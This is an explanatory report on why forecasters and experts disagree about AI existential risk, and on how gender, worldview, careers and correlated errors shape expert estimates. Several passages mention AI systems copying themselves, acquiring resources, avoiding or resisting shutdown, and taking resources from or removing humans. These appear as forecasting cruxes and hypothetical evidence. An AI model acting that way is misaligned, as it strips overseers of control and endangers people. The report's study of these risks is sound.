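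Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. In a closing survey, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and its version of the opponents' case mostly matched what the opponents wrote. The one notable exception was that the sceptics left out the concerned group's first argument, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right.

The project also mostly educated the sceptics. They received a reading list, beginning with Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays, and had three question sessions with AI risk experts. The concerned group received no equivalent instruction in the case for scepticism. The project was therefore a better test of whether the best case for AI risk would persuade sceptics than of whether the best case against it would persuade the concerned group.

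### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers collected about 250 ideas for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate. They turned 33 of them into quick forecasting questions, which participants spent about ten minutes on, and studied a few in more depth. Nearly all the questions would have an answer by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event it described was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened.

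The strongest crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The table shows the answers of a sceptic and a concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael. Rosenberg and colleagues use this pair because the question's effect on the two participants' disagreement was the median among all 121 possible pairs of opponents.

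| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if the evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two probabilities of a positive finding into one figure of about 22%. The pair should then expect a gap in 2030 of 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. Learning the answer would therefore narrow the 22.7-point gap by only about one point, or roughly 5%. A positive finding would widen the gap between Blake and Yael, because Yael would react more strongly. They should still expect to converge slightly, because there will probably be no such finding and Yael would then worry less.

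No single near-term question explained more than about 5–10% of the disagreement between the groups. The effects of several questions can't be added, because nobody asked participants about combinations of events. Some popular topics had no effect on the median member of either group. These included whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require AI systems to be tested before release.

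Arithmetic partly explains the small effects. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Confident sceptics, right or wrong, must therefore think they are unlikely to raise their estimates much.

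Each group would learn most by 2030 from whether people like themselves had changed their minds. If the median superforecaster from the tournament then put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more, the median sceptic would raise their own estimate from 0.1% to 1%. If at least three of five named alignment researchers said they had halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change.

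Participants may have given weight to a change of mind among people they trusted out of deference to friends and colleagues. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants took such a change as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. In either case, whom a person trusts affects which future events they will count as evidence, and each group trusted its own members more.

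### Agreement about a longer future

The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and included less extreme disasters. The organisers asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or reduce average wellbeing below 4 out of 10. The medians in the table needn't add up because each may come from a different person.

| When the disaster happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
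|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The size of the disagreement depends on the question and on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. At the start of the project, the concerned group's median forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 250 times the sceptics', a gap of 25 percentage points. Including less extreme disasters cuts the ratio to about five but widens the gap slightly, to 27 points. Extending the period to a thousand years cuts the ratio to 1.3 and the gap to 10 points. The sceptics evidently think that AI could do terrible harm, but that it will probably take longer and leave survivors.

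The sceptics don't expect AI progress to stall. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. Three sceptics said it would never happen.

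Sceptics explained the 400-year difference by arguing that the last few tasks would be the hardest to automate and that power over the physical world would require much better robots. Concerned participants replied that AI could act through humans or computer networks without robots, and that human-level AI would speed up its own improvement. Sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of cost or a collective decision, while the concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

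The groups disagreed even more about what goals AI systems would have. The median concerned participant put the chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 at 12%, compared with 0.02% for the median sceptic. Their estimates of the chance that people would use AI to cause extinction were much closer, at 0.5% and 0.03%. Many concerned participants expected advanced AI to take resources from humans or remove them as a threat, based on the argument from instrumental convergence. Sceptics answered that harmful goals are only a few of the many an AI might have, and that deception and violence are inefficient ways to achieve goals.

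A survey at the end of the 2022 tournament also suggests that much of the disagreement is about timing. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered it had given a median probability of 0.225% to extinction from AI by 2100, and the experts 2%. When they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, the medians were 1% and 6% for extinction by 2100, and 3% and 7% for extinction by 2200. The experts' median was nine times the superforecasters' in the first comparison and little more than twice as high in the last, though the later questions asked about extinction from any cause.

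### Two starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues found that many arguments depended on general views about how the world works. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out others when they arrived, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. Neither project measured exactly how much of the disagreement came from timing, AI's goals or other causes.

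The two groups also broke the problem down differently. A sceptic might list four things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, give each a 20% chance and multiply them to get 0.16%. A concerned participant might list four things that must all go right for humanity to survive and give each a 90% chance, which makes the chance of survival about 66% and the chance of extinction about 34%. Each step sounds reasonable, but the choice of list changes the answer by a factor of more than 200.

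A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting probability. Suppose one forecaster starts from past technologies, none of which has destroyed humanity, and puts the risk from AI at 0.1%. Another starts from cases in which a more capable species met a less capable one, and puts it at 25%. These probabilities were the two groups' initial medians. Both forecasters then learn that an AI system has resisted shutdown, and they agree that this is five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one.

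Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds of catastrophe = old odds × (probability of the evidence if catastrophe is coming ÷ probability of the evidence if it isn't)

The first forecaster's odds go from 1:999 to 5:999, a probability of about 0.5%. The second's go from 1:3 to 5:3, or 62.5%. Both reasoned correctly and agree about what the evidence means, but the gap between them has grown from 25 percentage points to 62. Equally strong good news would instead have moved them to 0.02% and 6.25%.

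Only a great deal of evidence could make the two forecasters converge. The first would need evidence 333 times as likely in a doomed world as in a safe one to reach the second's starting point of 25%. Four independent pieces of evidence as strong as the refusal to shut down would be enough, taking the first forecaster to 38% and the second to 99.5%. Two months of discussion can produce good arguments but few new observations that strong.

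Both reference classes have weaknesses. No earlier technology could make its own plans. The clean record of past technologies is also less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be alive to study a record that included human extinction. Comparing AI to the humans who hunted mammoths leaves out the fact that people design and test AI systems. Humans have also left many species alive, and one sceptic doubted that anyone would bother to hunt down every last cockroach.

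Real disagreements are harder to resolve than the one in the example because people also disagree about what the evidence means. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten participants said this would make catastrophe more likely and eight said less likely, with people from both groups on each side. Some thought such growth would show that AI was dangerously powerful, while others thought it would show that people had learned to control AI.

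The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* debated whether this is a general habit of mind. One suggested that the group's position requires such arguments, because people who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, while their opponents can point to history. Another agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that it is a bad sign when an argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records. The second point is strongest if the sceptics' records are relevant to AI extinction.

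### Two selected groups

The main argument for discounting the experts' estimates concerns how they came to take part. Many had ties to effective altruism, and half of the experts in the tournament dropped out. In the 2023 project, a funder that considers AI dangerous helped choose the participants who would argue for that view. One reader of the tournament's results suggested that experts who volunteer to spend months debating the end of the world are unusually open to strange ideas, which also raises their estimates. This is a guess, since neither project measured personality.

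The superforecasters had also been selected, for their accuracy mostly on questions that looked no more than two years ahead. In one project that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Most of the world changes little in seven months, so tournaments of this kind probably reward people who expect little to change. That habit may work very well for predicting next year's election but poorly for predicting a technology with no precedent.

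A good record on such questions is also weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small probabilities accurately. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 0.1% chance of happening. If those estimates are right, there is a 90% chance that none will happen. If the true chance of each is 1%, there is still a 37% chance that none will, so the forecaster could be wrong by a factor of ten and still have a perfect record.

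Superforecasters may also share much of the same information. In the tournament they were better than the experts at predicting other superforecasters' answers, but no better at predicting the experts'. Hadshar notes that this may be because superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Several of the 2023 sceptics also admitted that technical questions were far outside their expertise. Both groups' backgrounds may distort their estimates, and the projects can't show which distorts them more.

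The figures are also old. The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT's release, and the second project ended when GPT-4 was less than three months old, so neither group had seen most of what AI can do today. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Many more questions from both projects will have answers in 2030, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says these will help show whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views of existential risk from those who don't.

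## How gender, worldview and career interest affect judgements of risk

Men usually rate hazards as less serious than women do, but research suggests that gender alone explains less of this difference than it first appears to. This research mostly concerns pollution, nuclear power and chemicals. Most AI risk specialists are men, which might lower the field's estimates.

### The white male effect

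In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (1994), Flynn, Slovic and Mertz analysed telephone interviews with 1,512 English speakers across the United States. Respondents rated the health risk from 25 hazards, such as nuclear power, smoking and radon, from 1 (almost none) to 4 (high). White women gave higher average ratings than white men for all 25. White men also gave lower ratings than non-white men for most hazards, a pattern researchers now call the white male effect.

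Non-white men and women differed significantly on only one hazard, stress. If biology made women more cautious, the gap should have appeared among non-white people too. But the survey included only slightly more than 200 non-white people, so it could have missed modest differences. Ignorance of technology doesn't convincingly explain the gap either, because Flynn and colleagues cite a study in which female physical scientists rated nuclear risks higher than male physical scientists did.

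Many white men rated the risks much as everyone else did. Flynn and colleagues ranked the 616 white men by average rating and removed them one by one, starting with the least worried, until the remaining men had the same average as all the other respondents. They had to remove 246 men, or 40%. (A follow-up study, *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, gives the share as 30%.)

| | The 246 least worried white men | Everyone else |
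|---|---|---|
| Have a college or postgraduate degree | 43% | 26% |
| Call themselves conservative | 48% | 33% |
| Trust government and industry to manage technological risks | 48% | 31% |
| Think the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights | 43% | 31% |
| Oppose letting residents close a badly run nuclear plant | 50% | 25% |

The method guarantees part of this result, because any group with a low average will match everyone else if you remove enough of its least worried members. Another 124 people, mostly white women, gave ratings as low as those of the 246 white men, but Flynn and colleagues counted them among "everyone else". Comparing the two groups would have shown whether such attitudes accompany low ratings in anyone or only in white men.

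Flynn and colleagues suggest that white men may see less risk because they control and benefit from so much of the technology that creates it. They add that their data can't fully test this idea. Gender and race still predicted risk ratings after the researchers adjusted for income, education and politics.

### Worldview and identity

*Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2007) proposes that people accept or dismiss claims of danger in ways that protect the kind of society they prefer and their standing in it. For example, a man whose status comes from running a factory has a reason to doubt that factories are dangerous, even if he is not aware of it.

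Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested this theory in a survey of about 1,800 Americans. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (2005), an early draft that they later revised substantially, describes the results. The survey placed people on two scales. One ran from hierarchists, who accept that rank, sex or family should determine people's roles, to egalitarians, who don't. The other ran from individualists, who expect people to fend for themselves, to solidarists, who expect them to depend on one another. The table gives white respondents' average concern about nuclear power, global warming and pollution, with higher numbers meaning more concern.

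| Worldview | White men | White women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist and individualist | 2.61 | 2.90 | 0.29 |
| Hierarchist and solidarist | 2.80 | 3.07 | 0.27 |
| Egalitarian and individualist | 3.10 | 3.28 | 0.18 |
| Egalitarian and solidarist | 3.23 | 3.35 | 0.12 |

Worldview made a bigger difference among white men (0.62 between the top and bottom rows) than gender did within any row. Nearly half of the white men were both hierarchist and individualist, compared with 31% of white women and 8% of Black men, so white men's average concern was bound to be low. Once Kahan and colleagues took worldview into account, race no longer predicted concern.

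The gender gap was statistically significant in three of the four groups, the exception being egalitarian solidarists. In these figures, worldview therefore explains much of the white male effect, but not all of it. All the measured traits together, including worldview, accounted for only 27% of the variation in concern.

Under the theory, any kind of person can be afraid of some risks. The draft predicted, for example, that hierarchist women would be especially likely to believe that abortion endangers women's health, because they gain status from motherhood. If the same process affects views on AI, it could lead engineers who are proud of their systems to dismiss the danger, and people who have built their reputations on warning about AI to exaggerate it.

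### Disagreement among toxicologists

Members of the public may disagree about a chemical because some know more about it than others. Surveying toxicologists reduces this problem. *Intuitive Toxicology II* reports a 1993 survey by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, to which 150 of 490 members of Canada's toxicology society replied. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996) describes their 1994 survey of Britain's toxicology society, to which 312 of the 857 members replied.

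For 27 of 29 hazards, British women were more likely than British men to rate the risk as moderate or high. The gaps were widest for nuclear waste and nuclear reactors. Canadian women also tended to give higher ratings than their male colleagues, so professional training had not removed the gender gap.

An earlier American survey, *Intuitive Toxicology* (Neil and colleagues), had found that toxicologists' views also differed depending on whether they worked in industry, universities or government. The table shows how many respondents in each of the three surveys agreed that evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that it will cause cancer in humans.

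| | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% |

British toxicologists who worked in industry trusted animal tests more than academics did in general, but were more sceptical when a test found cancer. 52% of them agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, compared with 37% of academics. Their scepticism about cancer results looks like self-interest, but it could also be because industry staff do more product testing and may have seen more false alarms. Most of the British respondents (86%) also thought that animal cancer studies overestimate the risk to humans because some effects occur only at high doses.

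The effects of gender and employer are also hard to separate. Women made up 38% of the British academics but only 23% of the industry staff, so some of the apparent effect of working in industry may be due to gender, or the reverse. Slovic and colleagues conclude that only further research could tell the causes apart.

Both surveys also presented real test results for a chemical identified only as "B". In Canada, women tended to see stronger evidence than men did that it caused cancer, but gender and three other predictors together explained only about 16% of the variation in these judgements. The British study lists several traits that were associated with the same judgements, but not gender. Background seems to affect broad impressions of danger more reliably than it affects readings of particular data. An estimate of the probability of extinction is closer to a broad impression, because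 no test result bears on it as directly.

### Gender and concern about AI

AI experts show a wider gender gap than the public does. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2025) reports surveys of 1,013 people in the United States who had written papers for or spoken at 21 AI conferences, and of a national sample of 5,410 adults. The surveys ran from August to October 2024.

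| | Male experts | Female experts | Men in the public | Women in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 63% | 36% | 22% | 12% |
| It will be negative | 12% | 23% | 32% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 53% | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 81% | 64% | 31% | 18% |

About 210 of the experts were women, so a gap of 27 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. Part of the gap may come from differences in field. The conferences covered ethics, identity and policy as well as engineering, and women may have come more often from the fields that study AI's harms. Female experts were far more worried than male experts about data misuse, bias and inaccurate information, but similarly worried about job losses.

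Even a gap this wide between men and women has a limited effect on the overall result. Men made up 74% of the experts, and 56% of all the experts expected AI's effect to be positive. With equal numbers of men and women, about 50% would have.

Newer data cover only the public. In February 2026, American women were still more negative than men about AI's future, according to Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026). Unfamiliarity with AI probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because 44% of both men and women in the same survey used ChatGPT, although men were more likely to use several of its rivals.

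Racial differences in concern about AI are the opposite of the white male effect. In Pew Research Center's 2024 survey, 54% of white adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 47% of Black and Hispanic adults and 28% of English-speaking Asian adults. About 60% of both Republicans and Democrats distrusted companies to develop AI responsibly. If Kahan and colleagues are right that people dismiss dangers to protect their identity, this similarity between the parties suggests that views on AI had not yet become tied to identity in the way views on environmental issues had.

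Pew didn't compare experts by race because too few Black and Hispanic experts replied. Half of its experts were Asian and about a third were white, so Pew might have been able to compare those two groups.

### From concern to catastrophe

General concern about AI is a poor measure of how likely people think a catastrophe is. The closest question in the Pew survey was whether AI would cause major harm to humans within 20 years. 20% of experts thought this extremely or very likely, compared with 35% of the public. But "major harm" could mean far less than a catastrophe, and Pew's report doesn't break the answers down by gender.

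No study appears to have published median probabilities of AI catastrophe or extinction by gender or ethnicity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed AI researchers in 2016, but only about 22 respondents (5.4%) were women, too few for a useful comparison. The closest result on gender comes from the later AI Impacts survey, in which women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Women may therefore be more worried about AI in general but consider extinction less likely. If so, recruiting more women would make a panel more worried about bias and misinformation but lower its estimate of the probability of extinction.

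The evidence on where researchers studied is better, though place of study isn't the same as nationality or ethnicity. Researchers educated in Asia gave the highest extinction estimates, but they were also optimistic about AI. Grace and colleagues report that this group gave an "extremely good" outcome a median probability of 15%, compared with 10% among researchers educated in North America. People who had thought more about the subject also combined high extinction estimates with optimism.

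### Which way the field's make-up pushes

Most AI risk specialists are men, which might lower their estimates. Most also have technical training, which might lower them further. For 36 of 38 hazards, Canadian toxicologists were less likely than the Canadian public to see a high risk. But people often join the AI risk field because they are already worried, which raises the average estimate.

Whether a mostly male group of worried people gives higher or lower estimates than a balanced one depends on how strongly gender and recruitment each affect the average. Suppose women in AI research put the probability of catastrophe at 4% on average and men put it at 2%. A group that is 90% male would average 2.2% and an evenly split group 3%, so the surplus of men would lower the estimate by about a quarter. If worried people were also so much more likely to join that the average doubled, the mostly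 male group would average 4.4%, well above the 3% of an evenly split group without such recruitment. If recruitment raised the average by only a fifth, the mostly male group would average about 2.6%, still below 3%. Nobody has measured either effect for AI catastrophe, and men could give higher estimates than women.

Recruitment can also weaken the effect of gender. The white male effect came from men who tended to be conservative and to trust the institutions that manage technology. AE Studio's survey found hardly any conservatives among alignment researchers, so few such men seem to enter the field. The men in it may be no less worried about AI than the women. Gender could matter more among AI researchers in general, whose jobs don't select for worry about catastrophe.

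Many expert samples are subject to several of these pressures at once. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on 272 experts, 68% of them men, and notes that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than others. These two facts don't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

### Careers and funding

AI safety researchers often depend on donors who take the danger seriously, and they might lose their jobs if those donors stopped worrying. Staff at AI companies receive salaries and often hold shares, both of which depend on AI development continuing. People in either group could bias their estimates without lying, by examining unwelcome arguments more critically than welcome ones.

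| Hypothesis | What it predicts | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety funding raises estimates | People become more worried after taking safety jobs and less worried after leaving | Specialists give higher estimates than other AI researchers | Most specialists surveyed in 2020 had become less convinced of the field's best-known scenario |
| Company pay lowers estimates | Industry researchers give lower estimates than academics | Industry experts trust AI companies more | Both groups gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment |
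| Leaders exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful | Leaders give higher figures in public than in private | Some leaders publicly give 20% or more | Staff with less to gain from publicity give similar warnings |

Individual examples are easy to find for the first two hypotheses. Field cites Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as putting the probability of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates above 80% from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and above 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky. But their beliefs may have shaped their careers rather than the reverse.

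In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups differed much less in their confidence in government regulation. As with the toxicologists, the difference was largest where the answer reflected on the employer. Self-interest could explain this, but company staff may also know more about their employers' precautions, or may have taken their jobs because they already trusted the companies.

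High estimates of AI risk can benefit the company leaders who give them, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, even though these leaders seem to be speaking against their own interests. A high estimate can attract staff who care about safety, impress investors or encourage rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. But if low estimates are explained as playing down the danger and high ones as marketing, self-interest can explain any estimate a leader might give. Testing that theory would require specifying in advance when self-interest should lead to high estimates and when it should lead to low ones.

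Ordinary employees have less to gain from publicity, yet Evan Hubinger gave his high estimate after a colleague at Anthropic had resigned over similar concerns. In September 2026, leading AI researchers backed an Anthropic researcher's warning of human extinction (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Someone who gives up a well-paid job because of the danger is probably sincere but can still be wrong, and resigning can bring attention and a new career in AI safety. Employees who become less worried and stay in their jobs rarely make the news.

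The best test would follow the same people as they change jobs and collect their anonymous estimates before and after each move. If estimates jumped soon after a change of employer, with no major news about AI in between, incentives or new colleagues would be likely causes. If estimates changed before people moved, their beliefs would more likely have influenced their career choices. A one-off survey can't distinguish these cases.

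Proof of a motive would change how much an estimate should influence someone else, but it wouldn't show that the estimate is wrong. Suppose an observer thinks the danger from AI is equally likely to be high or low. A safety researcher would warn of high danger 90% of the time if it were high, but also 60% of the time if it were low. A company employee, with more to lose, would give the same warning only 30% of the time if the danger were high and 5% if it were low. The researcher's warning should raise the observer's confidence that the danger is high from 50% to 60%, while the employee's should raise it to about 86%.

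The same reasoning applies to reassurance. With these numbers, a safety researcher who says the danger is low should lower the observer's estimate to 20%, but a company employee who says so should lower it only to about 42%. If the researcher would warn of high danger just as often when the danger was low, the warning would not be evidence either way and should leave the estimate at 50%.

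## Why agreement among similar experts is weaker evidence

Suppose one expert's warning should raise an observer's confidence that AI is dangerous from 50% to 60%. If ten such experts reach the same view independently, their warnings together should raise it to about 98%. If all ten took the view from a single essay, the last nine warnings add nothing and the observer should stay at 60%. Most groups fall between these two cases, and even a modest amount of shared error makes a large group's agreement only slightly stronger evidence than a small group's.

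### Independent and shared errors

An expert's error is the gap between their estimate and the right answer. For the probability of an AI catastrophe, the right answer is best thought of as the probability someone would give if they correctly weighed all of today's evidence. Since estimates run from below 0.1% to above 50%, it makes sense to measure errors on a logarithmic scale, where confusing 1% with 2% is about as bad as confusing 10% with 20%.

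Suppose each of n experts is as likely to be too high as too low, and their errors have variance s². The correlation between any two experts' errors is r. If r is 0, one expert's mistake reveals nothing about another's, and if r is 1, everyone makes the same mistake. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

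[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] ÷ n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

As the number of experts (n) grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but r, the correlation between their errors, stays the same. The typical error of 100 experts' average is 10% of one expert's if their errors are independent, but 55% if r is 0.3.

The average of m independent experts has a variance of s²/m. Setting this equal to the formula above and solving for m gives the effective number of independent experts:

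m = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

For 100 experts with r = 0.3, the effective number is 100 ÷ 30.7, or about 3.3. Adding more experts can't raise it above 1/r.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, going from 100 experts to 1,000 adds almost no information, because either group is equivalent to about 3.3 independent experts. Adding one outsider whose errors are just as large but unrelated to the group's would raise that number to about 4.3, provided the outsider's answer got nearly a quarter of the total weight.

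Shared error is also invisible in a survey's results. If every expert's estimate is too high by the same amount, the spread of the estimates stays the same. Statisticians normally calculate a survey's margin of error from that spread, so it leaves out the shared error. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, this method would make the average look more than six times as precise as it is.

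### The diversity prediction theorem

Another result holds for any set of forecasts, whether or not the errors are correlated. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, use it to explain why crowds can be accurate when their members aren't:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

The average squared error of a group's forecasts equals their variance plus the squared error of the average forecast. To prove this, we split each person's error into (forecast − average) + (average − truth). When we square this and average over the group, the cross term disappears because deviations from an average sum to zero.

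Suppose three people forecast what percentage of working hours will involve generative AI, and the answer turns out to be 10%. The table compares two such groups whose members are equally wrong as individuals. The groups differ only in the third person, who is six points too high in one and six points too low in the other.

| | Errors on both sides | Errors mostly on one side |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 4, 13, 16 | 4, 13, 4 |
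| Average forecast | 11 | 7 |
| Average squared error | 27 | 27 |
| Variance of the forecasts | 26 | 18 |
| Squared error of the average | 1 | 9 |

Adding a person with different views can make a group's average forecast less accurate. If a badly informed fourth person joins the first group and forecasts 31%, the variance rises from 26 to 94.5, but the average squared error rises more, from 27 to 130.5, so the squared error of the group's average rises from 1 to 36. In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) gives a similar example in which diversity more than triples and the squared error grows over fortyfold. He criticises the social scientist Scott Page for telling students that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its members think alike, though he notes that Page avoids this mistake in a later book.

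The theorem does imply that a divided group must contain people who are badly wrong. The squared error of the group's average can't be negative, so the members' average squared error is at least as large as the variance of their estimates. When AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment range from 0% to 70%, many of them must be far from the right answer, whatever it is.

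### Hong and Page's claim about diverse groups

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page found that a team picked at random from a diverse pool of intelligent problem solvers outperformed a team of the best individuals. They used a computer simulation in which simple programs search for the highest of 2,000 points arranged in a ring. Each program has three step lengths, such as 12, 4 and 5, and moves whenever one of its steps leads to a higher point. When it gets stuck, the next team member takes over.

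Grim, Singer and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times with teams of nine (*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, 2019). The random team beat the team of the best individual programs 97.6% of the time, though its average score was only about 2% higher. The best programs tended to have the same step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which Page later called as true as 1 + 1 = 2. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem assumes that no problem solver always finds the best answer alone, but that all of them together always do. It compares a random team large enough to include everyone with a team of copies of the single best problem solver.

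Thompson illustrated this with six problem solvers and a die, where each roll picks one solver. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick all six. If you instead roll 10,000 times and keep the fifty best picks, you get fifty copies of the best solver. The group with all six does better than the fifty copies, but an employer can't hire fifty copies of one applicant, so Thompson concluded that the theorem has no bearing on hiring. She also objected to the theorem's influence, since organizations such as NASA and the US Geological Survey had cited Page's work on diversity.

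Thompson reproduced the simulation's result too, but attributed it to randomness, because teams chosen to be as diverse as possible did worse than the typical random team. Grim and colleagues reply that some kinds of diverse team regularly beat random ones, and that the missing condition in the theorem is easy to add. They object instead that the simulation's "best" programs are just lucky. The heights are random, so a program that does well on one ring is no better than others on the next. When Grim and colleagues made the problems more alike, so that skill carried over from one to another, teams of experts usually won. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* similarly concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when.

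The dispute has little bearing on estimates of AI catastrophe. Hong and Page's problem solvers all recognise a better answer as soon as one of them finds it, and their groups always end up unanimous, as Romaniega points out. Superforecasters and AI risk experts, by contrast, debated for months and barely changed their estimates. In *Making the Difference*, Page extends his case for diversity from problem solving to prediction, where the argument from correlated errors is much stronger than the disputed theorem. Earlier research cited in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* suggests that diversity matters more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, and less when they solve hard technical problems.

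### How AI experts could come to share mistakes

Many people entered AI safety through the same few works, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Holden Karnofsky's essays. If an argument in these works has an unnoticed flaw, everyone who relies on it makes the same mistake. People who picture the same catastrophe scenario may also overlook the same obstacles to it, or the same alternative routes to catastrophe. Independent checks could catch such mistakes, but Navaie found none in the ten alignment papers he studied. He is now extending the study to at least 30 papers, with a second person to code them.

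Deference to respected figures can have a larger effect. The typical concerned participant in the 2023 debate project would have lowered their estimate sharply if a few respected alignment researchers had halved theirs. Deferring this way can be sensible, but it makes the group's agreement weaker evidence.

Suppose 100 experts with independent views each move 40% of the way towards the estimate of one famous person, who is no more reliable than they are. Each expert's estimate becomes more accurate because it now combines two opinions, and the variance of individual errors falls by 48%. But the group's average becomes much less accurate, because the correlation between the experts' errors rises from 0 to about 0.31, which makes the variance of the average about sixteen times as large.

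A published estimate can influence experts' answers, just as a famous person can. People tend to give answers close to a number they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring. The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome in the AI Impacts surveys has stayed at 5% and made headlines. Researchers who remember that number may answer about 5% in the next survey, and its result will then look like fresh confirmation. Nobody knows how strong this effect is among AI experts. Experts don't always follow well-known numbers. In the 2022 tournament, for example, the nuclear experts gave a much higher estimate than Toby Ord's.

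On forums such as LessWrong, people can read the arguments, see who endorses them and learn others' estimates before settling on their own. Even experts who have never met can share errors. If a field mainly attracts people who already believe the risk is high, and they are wrong, they will all be wrong in the same direction.

Experts may agree about AI because they have all understood the same sound argument, rather than because they share an error. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* describes how top performers at a task tend to resemble one another because the best methods are alike. Even so, the tenth person to accept an argument adds much less evidence than the first, unless they checked it in a way the others hadn't.

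### Experiments on social influence

Lorenz and colleagues tested what happens when people see one another's estimates. They recruited 144 students in Zurich, divided them into groups of 12 and asked six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police had recorded in 2006. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers they saw either the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or, as a control, no information about the others' answers.

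Seeing other people's estimates made the students' answers much more alike but hardly changed the group's overall accuracy. The true answer ended up closer to the edge of the group's range, so an outsider who trusted that range was more likely to be misled. The students also became more confident. These effects appeared without any discussion, leaders or pressure to agree. They were weaker on easier questions.

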